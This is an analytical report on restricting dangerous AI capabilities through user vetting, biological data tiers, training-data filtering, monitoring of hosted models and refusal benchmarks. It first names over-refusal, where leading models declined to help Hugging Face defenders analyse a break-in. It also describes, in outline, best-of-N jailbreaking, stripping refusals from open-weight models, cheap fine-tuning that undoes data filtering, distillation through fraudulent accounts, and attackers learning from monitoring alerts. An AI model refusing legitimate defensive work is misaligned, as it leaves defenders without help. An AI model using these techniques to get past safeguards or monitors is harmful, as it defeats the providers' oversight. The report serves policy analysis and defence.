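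Many security workers complain that the leading models refuse too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In the best-known example, Hugging Face staff asked leading American models to help analyse data from the July break-in, and the models declined because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost*.

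Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, concluded that safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can still get capable models. Attackers can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, while defenders who follow the rules have to wait for permission. In a July letter supporting open weights, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, similarly argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

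Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed that the safeguards were creating an opening for competitors but opposed simply removing them. He told CNA that American companies should replace uniform refusals with controlled access to capabilities. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access by admitting it to Trusted Access for Cyber.

That helped with later work, but the admission came after Hugging Face had needed the model. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within a few days and may take a few weeks over Red Team applications, which is far too slow for a company that has just discovered an intruder. Organisations can apply before an incident, but those without a security team are probably the least likely to. Quick, temporary approval for emergencies would help them, but attackers could fake an emergency to get it.

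The complaint is stronger against a model that refuses everyone than against a tiered system. If the restricted models are better than anything attackers can download, vetted defenders have an advantage over attackers, and the people without it are those who failed the vetting or never applied. The advantage lasts only until an open-weight model matches the restricted ones.

Justicz, a vetted user, told TechCrunch that OpenAI seemed to have made Daybreak Blue worse at finding flaws in recent months. If he is right, defenders can lose capabilities even when they have done nothing differently, which makes it hard to plan work that depends on a tier.

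### Small firms and poorer countries

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,980 legitimate applicants in the example come from small firms or unfamiliar institutions, and that vetting refuses 30% of them but only 2.2% of the rest. The provider would still refuse about 499 legitimate applicants in total and could still report a 5% error rate.

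Carter and Butchello think such differences are likely because measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over new or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A genuine researcher without an institutional email address or a list of publications may have no standard way to prove their legitimacy. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, including accepting a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing. One of their interviewees wanted a person to judge the evidence rather than automated checks.

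By contrast, OpenAI's stated principles are to use clear, objective criteria and more automation over time, so that access doesn't depend on arbitrary manual decisions. Automation makes it possible to admit thousands of people and applies the same rule to everyone, but that rule can still exclude someone whose country issues documents the system doesn't recognise. A sensible compromise would be to approve easy cases automatically and have people review the refusals, which in the example means 517 reviews instead of 10,000.

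Individual researchers cannot currently get Anthropic's Red Team access, however good their record. This rule has a plausible security reason, because an organisation is easier to hold responsible and has a business to lose. But it also excludes some skilled people who find and report flaws on their own, and they can get only Defense access.

Cost is another barrier. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and computing to find several exploitable flaws, which is cheap for a large company but not for a volunteer who maintains open-source software. Anthropic has launched a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, and by April OpenAI had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. These programmes give such projects some of the benefit of the strongest models, even if their maintainers never get access to them.

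Hosted access can also be fairer than publishing a model's weights. Carter and Butchello point out that someone who downloads a biological model needs the hardware to run it and the expertise to make it work, while a well-designed hosted service supplies both. A poorer laboratory may therefore benefit more from a free account than from free weights.

This depends on the laboratory trusting the host. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that international users might have trouble taking part in a platform run by the US government. One added that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves if they fear losing funding over their research interests. Anthropic's Specialized tier raises a similar problem, since a power company in another country would need a review involving the American government before testing its own grid with the fewest restrictions.

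### Who decides who is trusted

When OpenAI expanded its programme in April, its researcher Fouad Matin contrasted the company's approach with choosing a few favoured organisations. He told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. At the time, Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to its first Glasswing partners.

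OpenAI still has to choose who gets access. Its help page says that approval depends partly on an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, a criterion that concerns the applicant's usefulness rather than their honesty. Some approved customers also got GPT-6 Cyber before others. This is defensible because a company that protects millions of users can do more with early access than one that protects only itself, but it also gives large companies a head start over smaller competitors.

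The providers also have commercial interests in the outcome. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competing for security customers, and some of the companies they vet sell security services of their own. In late October OpenAI began telling members of Daybreak Blue that it would use data from sessions on their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had asked it not to. Members were angry because they feared OpenAI would train models on their work and compete with their businesses.

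Matin told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. That answers the specific complaint if OpenAI keeps to it, but defenders who need the strongest models still have to accept the provider's conditions or go without.

If companies published their criteria and their reasons for refusals, favouritism would be easier to detect, and an appeal to someone outside the company would let applicants challenge it. For biology, Carter and Butchello also suggest an independent platform that hosts tools from many developers and applies the same rules to all users. This would separate decisions about access from the sale of the model. Such a platform would be harder to arrange for frontier models, because developers would have to let someone else run their most valuable product, or at least decide who could use it.

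Governments can check companies' decisions, as the US government does to some extent in Anthropic's Specialized tier. They also have threat information that companies lack. But a government may favour its own industries or allies, and a foreign applicant has even less influence over the US government than over a company that wants its business.

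## Tiered access to hazardous biological data

Vetting and safeguards restrict the use of a model that already has a dangerous ability. A government or research funder could act earlier and restrict the data from which a model would learn that ability. This is most attractive for open-weight models, which users can download and retrain to stop refusing requests. Such retraining mostly uncovers what the model has already learned. If the model was not trained on the relevant data, there may be little to uncover, and anyone who wants the ability has to find the data and train the model on it.

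Such data is also harder to produce than to use. Many people have the skills and computing power to train a biological model, which is usually far smaller than a leading chatbot, but measuring how mutations change a virus takes a suitable laboratory, expertise and money. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that data controls may be among the most effective ways to slow the spread of dangerous biological models.

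### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

At a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to keep AI from helping anyone develop biological weapons, including through controls on data. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), Bloomfield, Black and colleagues developed the call into a proposal that governments, funders and other organisations restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and regularly reassess the restrictions. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them.

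| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | anyone | optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | general patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | users of a managed service | download logs and limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
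| BDL-2 | how viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | users with a verified identity | hardware security keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
| BDL-3 | how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and evade immunity or treatment | users with approval for a particular use | trusted research environments, decoy records |
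| BDL-4 | what makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural strains | users who pass screening in advance | facial recognition, fuller records of where data came from |

BDLs do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name. For example, an experiment in a biosafety level 3 laboratory may produce data at BDL-0.

The levels depend heavily on the difference between sequences and functional data. A sequence is the text of a genome or protein. Functional data link changes in that text to what the virus does, such as how well it spreads. Bloomfield and colleagues place functional data higher because they think a virus's behaviour is difficult to predict from its genome alone, which they acknowledge is an assumption. Several models already predict viral fitness (roughly, how well a variant works and reproduces) from sequences, and the levels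 will need revision if such models keep improving.

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in trusted research environments and could not export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Some of the other controls are not ready. Hidden marks in a sequence may not survive editing or laboratory work, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that durably hiding data during research "may be very difficult or impossible".

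The rules would cover only new data. Lead researchers would classify a project before collecting data, a committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. A new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. It would be independent of the NIH, which funds much of the research, and its rules would also bind private laboratories, which many American biosafety rules do not cover.

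The wording of the levels partly undermines the aims of the proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policies for requiring scientists to judge whether it is "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment will make a pathogen more infectious, because people can disagree about this indefinitely. But they use the same phrase to define every restricted level. The Board would have to replace it with a list of specific viral families, data types and quantities, which does not exist yet. BDL-1 is also broad, and as worded could include the genome of a plant virus from a potato field. Registering to download one such genome would be a small burden, but there are a great many of them, and restricting them all is hard to reconcile with a promise to restrict very little.

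### Biological models trained without viral data

The developers of ESM3, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses from the training data of its open version, along with sequences on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. This made the model substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly worse at this for other proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

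Evo 2 is a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, compared the model's predictions with laboratory measurements of mutated proteins. The predictions matched the measurements well for bacterial and human proteins but showed no correlation with them for proteins from viruses that infect humans. ScienceBlog reported that when the team tried to make Evo 2 produce proteins of disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random".

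These tests cover the models as released, but anyone can train an open-weight model further. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) further trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. For comparison, they trained another version on bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria.

They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model chooses between when it predicts the next letter. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random scores 4 and a perfect one scores 1. They also tested whether each version could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies, although that virus was not in any version's training data. The last column of the table shows how often a version would rank a mutation that helps above one that does not.

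| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the 110 viruses | Perplexity on 12 other human viruses | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.84 | 3.83 | about 50% |
| Further trained on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 | about 50% |
| Further trained on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 | 59% |

The released model performed close to chance. Further training helped a lot with the viruses in the new training set but only a little with the other 12, where the difference from the bacteriophage version was not statistically significant. The 59% score is better than chance, but an existing specialised tool scored 80%. Further training therefore partly reversed the effect of the exclusion, but an attacker would have done better at this task with the specialised tool than with Evo 2.

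The study provides little evidence of real harm. Black and colleagues tested only the model's predictions, did not use it to design anything and made nothing in a laboratory. They had to shorten the DNA sequences the model could process, which may have made it look weaker than it is. They also doubt that perplexity is the right measure, because an attacker can tolerate many failures. A model that is usually wrong but occasionally produces a working design could be more dangerous than one that predicts known viruses well.

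Black and colleagues also had no copy of Evo 2 trained on the full data, so they could not say how much of the lost ability came back. Maiwald and colleagues solved this by training their own protein models, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. At the largest size, leaving out viral proteins lowered the correlation by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements and had almost no effect on the 186 non-viral sets.

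Most of the average drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while results for the influenza family barely changed. This may be because the models were better at retroviruses to begin with, so their performance had further to fall.

The effect of leaving data out grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for larger models. But further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the performance, and took less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. That figure excludes the cost of finding the data, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. They too measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm, and there is no benchmark yet for estimating one from the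 other.

### Language models trained without dual-use biology

A chatbot learns biology from text, so its developer has to remove documents rather than sequences. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the total. A weaker filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored those it judged harmless.

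The filtered models did no better than chance on one set of questions about dual-use biology, and their general knowledge did not decline. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology quickly weakened those added safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

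Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a 10,000-step attack would cost about $50 in computing, so resistance to one is weaker protection than it sounds. The dataset is the expensive part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and test questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore protects a model to the extent that attackers cannot get the missing data, which is a good argument for restricting the data as well.

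Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the information along with the question. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a relevant scientific abstract, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such abstracts itself, but so could the user. Access controls on the source would prevent both from getting the information, at least if it is not yet public.

These tests used multiple-choice questions that served as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but contained little of it. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, against 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues removed many questions that a model could answer by such tricks. Even a good test of this kind measures only what a model knows, not whether it could guide somebody through laboratory work.

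### The dispute over H5N1 research in 2011 and 2012

Governments and scientists have tried to restrict new pathogen data before. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier submitted his results to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

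In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials would find a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need. This would have been tiered access, but nobody had built a system for it. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's flu researchers qualified, who would hold the full papers and how to stop recipients from passing them on. A 1985 presidential directive made this harder because it generally left federally funded basic research either classified or unrestricted.

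Experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2012 preferred full publication after a delay, and did not think anyone could quickly set up a workable system for limiting access. In March the American board reviewed revised versions of the papers, which made the viruses look less deadly than early reports had suggested. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*, and he applied for one under protest. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

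The dispute suggests that restrictions should be planned before the results exist. By the time the board acted, reviewers had read the manuscripts and Fouchier had described his work at a conference. To avoid this, Bloomfield and colleagues propose classifying a project before it starts and having trusted research environments ready. Their proposal would not settle the disagreement about the benefits of publication. Supporters of publication argued that health officials needed to know which changes to look for in wild birds and poultry, and many of those officials worked in countries with no say in the American decision.

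### Data that already have copies everywhere

Restricting access to a genome that GenBank already shares with archives abroad would achieve almost nothing. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and propose restricting only new data, so the value of their proposal depends on how much that data would add to what is already public.

Restricting access to basic sequences may achieve fairly little. Maiwald and colleagues restored their models' abilities entirely with public data. Restricting new functional data could matter more, because laboratories have measured only a small part of what mutations do in dangerous viruses. But some functional data are public too. Black and colleagues checked Evo 2's predictions against published measurements for the COVID-19 virus, of a kind that would fall under the upper access levels if a laboratory produced them today.

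One finding suggests that restrictions could work virus by virus. When Maiwald and colleagues left only some viral families out of a mid-sized model's training data, the model lost ability mainly on those families and could not make up for it with data on others. If this also holds for larger models and functional data, restricting new data on a poorly studied virus would help even though data on better-known viruses are public. Restricting new data would help least with the most-studied viruses, which include several of the most dangerous.

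### Outbreaks in which speed matters most

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because sharing data quickly can save many lives. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies this exception to early 2020. Much of the early research on how the coronavirus enters cells and escapes antibodies might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and perhaps before the panel's first meeting.

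An emergency exception to access restrictions could come too late if it depended on a WHO declaration. Scientists published the first SARS-CoV-2 genome on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and the NIH had settled on the design of their vaccine by 13 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January and called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, 20 and 61 days after the genome was published.

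But that design relied on the genome and on earlier research into related coronaviruses. A genome would fall under BDL-1, which requires only managed access. GISAID, the database most countries used to share coronavirus genomes, already makes users identify themselves and accept its terms, and scientists still shared millions of genomes through it. Some users have complained that GISAID suspended their access without good reason, so even light controls need a quick appeals process. The BDL system would probably have caused little delay to the first vaccines. Work on antibody treatments and new variants depends more on functional data and would have been at greater risk of delay.

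A government could reduce the delay by lifting the restrictions automatically once a health authority confirmed that a new virus was spreading between people. The panel would then meet to decide whether to bring them back, but nobody could recall data released during a false alarm. Alternatively, the government could approve virology laboratories in advance, so that they could share restricted data with each other from the first day of an outbreak. That would keep the data from the public, but it would also exclude useful newcomers. Many people who contributed to the COVID-19 response had never worked on coronaviruses before.

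### Foreign repositories that do not take part

Suppose the United States adopts the levels and a large repository abroad does not. American laboratories would have to keep their new data out of that repository, but scientists elsewhere could still publish their data there, and developers everywhere could download it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect agreement to be difficult.

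Partial participation could still help for a while, because few laboratories can produce large amounts of functional data on dangerous viruses. If most of them are in participating countries, a repository elsewhere will have less data to share, unless projects move abroad to avoid the rules. A country could also keep its data to itself and train models on them. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders then cannot easily judge what those models can do.

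Countries that supply virus samples also have reason to distrust a system run from Washington. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 samples with the WHO because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. If researchers in a country with an outbreak had to ask an American committee for data on their own virus, their government might well stop sharing samples too. That would make new diseases harder to monitor, so foreign scientists probably need a say in the decisions as well as access to the data.

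### The open-science objection

A year before the levels appeared, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argued against broad restrictions on training data. Developers cannot easily tell which features of the data lead a model to a particular prediction, so they cannot remove the few records that would teach it to make a virus more dangerous while keeping those that would teach it to make a viral vaccine safe. They would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research, and the best models depend on having as much data as possible.

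Bloomfield and colleagues reply that they would leave nearly all biological data open and would control access to the rest without banning its use. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have the data, but nobody should post them where "no one can track who downloads" them. She and her colleagues also expect that, without a plan, governments will react to some future scare with cruder rules. If the most dangerous data are hard to get, developers can also publish the weights of biological models with less worry, which would help open science.

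The experiments partly support the reply. For the mid-sized model of Maiwald and colleagues, leaving out only the proteins of viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the database. Leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8%, about 42 times as much, but the drop in the model's performance on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed in either case. So a narrow restriction can achieve much of the effect of a broad one, with little harm to other fields.

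The objection remains strong within virology because the data that show how a virus escapes antibodies also help scientists design vaccines, and no filter can separate the two uses. Virologists would depend on the access system, and experience with such systems has been mixed. NIH committees that review requests for human genetic data can take months, and scientists have complained that some refusals seemed arbitrary. Small laboratories would also need someone to pay for secure computing, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform.

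O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the burden of restrictions on users of hosted models. A developer could filter dual-use biology out of the training data, put that material in a separate database, and connect the model to it only for trusted users. Everyone would use the same model, and the developer could revoke access to the database without retraining the model.

### CEPI's plan and the state of adoption

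No government or funder appears to have adopted the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by late 2026. In April, the American engineering-biology consortium EBRC (2026) was still urging the federal government to build tiered access to its biological data. It warned that combining federal datasets without tiers would give attackers a single target, and that several individually harmless records could together reveal a pathogen's characteristics. A scheme that classifies each dataset separately, as the BDLs mostly do, could miss the second danger.

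The NIH already uses tiered data access, but to protect privacy. Its All of Us programme keeps less sensitive health data in a Registered Tier and whole genomes in a Controlled Tier. Researchers can train a model on the data inside the programme's workbench, but they cannot take the model out.

Tiered access for biosecurity has come closest to adoption in a plan by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccines. CEPI is developing the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI platform that will combine data and tools for work ranging from tracking pathogens to preparing applications to regulators. It is meant to help the world develop a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, say that users will face stricter checks to access data and tools that are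 easier to misuse. The approach resembles the one that Carter and Butchello propose for biological AI tools, but it also covers data.

CEPI plans to use the same tiers to protect patient records, commercial secrets and data that countries share under international agreements. This could make the system cheaper to run, since a single contract can cover all these purposes. As further safeguards, CEPI plans to leave data with the organisations that own them and have an AI agent monitor the platform for signs of misuse. Technical development was only beginning in 2026, so nobody yet knows how well any of this works.

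CEPI also wants responsible users anywhere in the world to have access, especially in an emergency, and intends to set clear, objective criteria in advance. Participants at a workshop that CEPI and the WHO's African office held in Nairobi in March 2026 asked instead that decisions about trusted users consider local context. Setting objective criteria in advance conflicts to some extent with considering local context, as it does in vetting for AI tools, and judging each applicant individually would use up some of the 100 days.

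## Monitoring of users and copies

Some malicious people pass vetting and get access to a model, but the provider can still catch them by monitoring how they use it. Monitoring copies means finding out who has the weights or a dataset, and on which machines.

A provider that hosts a model can monitor its use because every request passes through the provider's computers. Nobody can reliably monitor the use or copies of an open-weight model, and its developer sees at most how often people download the file from the developer's own page.

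### From a request to a closed account

Providers differ in the details, but monitoring of a hosted model generally works like this:

1. The provider links each request to an account and to what it knows about the owner, such as a name, payment details and an internet address.
2. Classifiers check the request and the answer immediately, and may block them or pass the request to a weaker model.
3. The provider stores requests and answers for a limited time. OpenAI keeps its abuse logs for up to 30 days by default. The help page Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives a minimum of 30 days for all Fable and Mythos models.
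4. Other programs search the stored records for patterns across conversations and accounts.
5. People read some of the conversations that the programs flag. At Anthropic, only a small set of approved reviewers can do this.
6. The provider may then warn the user, restrict or close the account, or go to the police.

Classifiers affect a noticeable share of ordinary use. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions were switched to an older model. Many of the switches in biology were false alarms, so Anthropic later loosened the safeguards.

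False alarms are also the main difficulty in the later steps. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them malicious, and a program flags 90% of the malicious ones and 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 10,090 conversations, fewer than one in 100 of which is malicious. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 105 people working eight-hour days. A second program that discards 95% of the false alarms, but also 10% of the real ones, would reduce this to about six people. The provider would then miss 19 of the 100 malicious conversations instead of 10.

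Some misuse shows up only when a program compares many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier that looks at one request at a time may treat each blocked attempt as routine, but 300 versions of the same question from one account are easy to spot in a log.

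Requests worth reviewing together don't have to resemble each other. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze described a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Both conversations could be innocent, even taken together, but a reviewer would want to see them side by side.

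### The conflict with privacy

Comparing requests over time requires storing them, but many businesses have contracts that forbid the provider to do so. Under this arrangement, called zero data retention, the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because they handle other people's confidential information.

Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It predicted that customers would dislike the change but said it was essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Many businesses declined to use the model, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to run its verified tests on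 Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret test questions.

In August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect patterns across requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains how it works. Conversations stay in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls. Automated systems look through related conversations, and if they find a risk, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content, for example to appeal against a decision. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for people to review.

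Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, Anthropic's programs scan a rolling window of those records, and the alerts go straight to the customer.

| Arrangement | Where the content stays | Who can read flagged content |
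|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | storage that the customer controls | the customer |
| OpenAI, private retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | no one at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, safety retention | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Anthropic, standard rule for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic's servers | approved Anthropic reviewers |
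| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | the customer |

OpenAI can impose safety retention on a customer if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, but it must first give the customer written notice. The notice protects honest customers from having their data read secretly, but it also warns dishonest ones.

Both new systems suit an honest customer whose access is misused by someone else, such as a rogue employee or a thief with stolen login details. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business accounts. The systems are weaker if the customer is the attacker, since the attacker can learn from an alert which behaviour to change. The provider can still close the account, but it has less evidence to distinguish a real attack from an authorised test.

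The DeepLearning.AI article objects that promising employees can't see conversations is different from promising the company's systems can't. A program written by the company has to decrypt the conversations before it can scan them. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or its criteria for judging something unsafe. OpenAI has since released a technical white paper.

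Anthropic's system was due to reach customers in phases from the autumn. In late November, Anthropic was still letting eligible businesses use Fable with zero retention for internal work. Its classifiers continue to check each request, but for these customers it has temporarily given up much of the monitoring it called essential in August. Commercial pressure evidently had a strong influence on this decision. People with ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions were not offered a choice, because OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing only for businesses and developers.

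### Distillation through ordinary answers

Distillation, which means training a second model on a hosted model's answers, is hard to catch because it involves no break-in and the provider intended to give each answer. Answers that include the hosted model's reasoning are especially useful for this training. A distiller can also ask the hosted model to grade the second model's attempts, then train the second model on the grades.

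Safeguards limit how much dangerous knowledge a distiller can copy directly, because the distiller has no answer to train on when the hosted model refuses a question. Distillation still transfers general skill in programming or science, and the new model may not refuse dangerous questions. Its developer may also publish the weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month Google also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning.

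Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. To find the campaigns, the company had to compare accounts and look for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and prompts that followed the same template. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the 24,000 accounts to three companies, so the number of accounts a provider closes is a poor measure of how many people misuse its models.

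Sceptics doubt that the copying mattered much, at least for DeepSeek. If each averaged 5,000 tokens, its 150,000 exchanges would contain 750 million tokens, or 0.005% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But developers use carefully chosen answers late in training, when a small collection can have a large effect. The argument from small volume is also weaker for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges. Outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts without Anthropic's logs, and a company that is only comparing its model with Claude also sends large numbers of systematic prompts.

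Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, replied that Anthropic had itself stolen training data. In 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Musk's point about fairness is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

Providers can make distillation harder by hiding the model's full reasoning, capping requests or checking identities more strictly. Each measure also makes the service a little worse for honest customers, who may, for example, want to see the reasoning to judge whether an answer is right.

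### Sharing information between providers

A single provider can't easily see work that a user spreads over several providers. Providers share warnings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and dangerous capabilities. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to exchange signs of distillation, but were unsure how much competition law allowed them to share.

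Privacy also limits what providers can share. A provider can more easily share a suspicious internet address, or a template that appears in thousands of prompts, than a customer's conversations. If the customer has a zero-retention agreement, the provider may have only a label such as "cyber, severe" to share, which gives another company little to search for.

Sharing warnings between providers also spreads mistakes. If every provider acted on one provider's false alarm, an innocent security researcher could lose access to all the leading models in a day and might not know whom to ask for a review. Providers could reduce this danger by treating a shared warning as a reason to investigate an account rather than close it.

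American banks face a similar problem with money laundering. Under certain conditions, a provision of the Patriot Act protects them from lawsuits when they share suspicions with each other. Comparable protection would probably encourage AI companies to share more. But it would do nothing about providers outside the arrangement, or about people who run an open-weight model themselves.

### How refusals differ between hosted and open-weight models

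Someone blocked by one provider may get an answer from another model. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested how much refusals vary among 52 language models from ten developers. The test, from the American biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. Models should refuse 398 of them when the user is an unvetted member of the public. The other 144 are harmless, though some come close to what a model should refuse.

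Marshall and colleagues gave each model each prompt ten times, and automated graders judged whether the response contained what the user had asked for. Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of risky prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hosted model, refused the most. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, but still less than half.

The team tested four of the hosted models again on 2 July, only weeks after the first run.

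| Model | Access | Risky prompts refused, first test | 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | hosted | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | hosted | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | hosted | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | hosted | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B | open-weight | 47.1% | not retested |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 33.4% | not retested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | open-weight | 5.6% | not retested |

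Gemini's improvement shows how a host can update safeguards. In the first test, none of its refusals came from a filter in Google's service, but in July nearly all of them did, and it still answered almost every harmless prompt. GPT-5.5 and Grok, however, became more permissive over the same weeks, so an evaluation of a hosted model can soon be out of date.

Hosting makes strong safeguards possible but doesn't guarantee them. Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12% of the risky prompts. Even the four best models were weak on one topic, which the researchers keep secret and which accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts they wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it.

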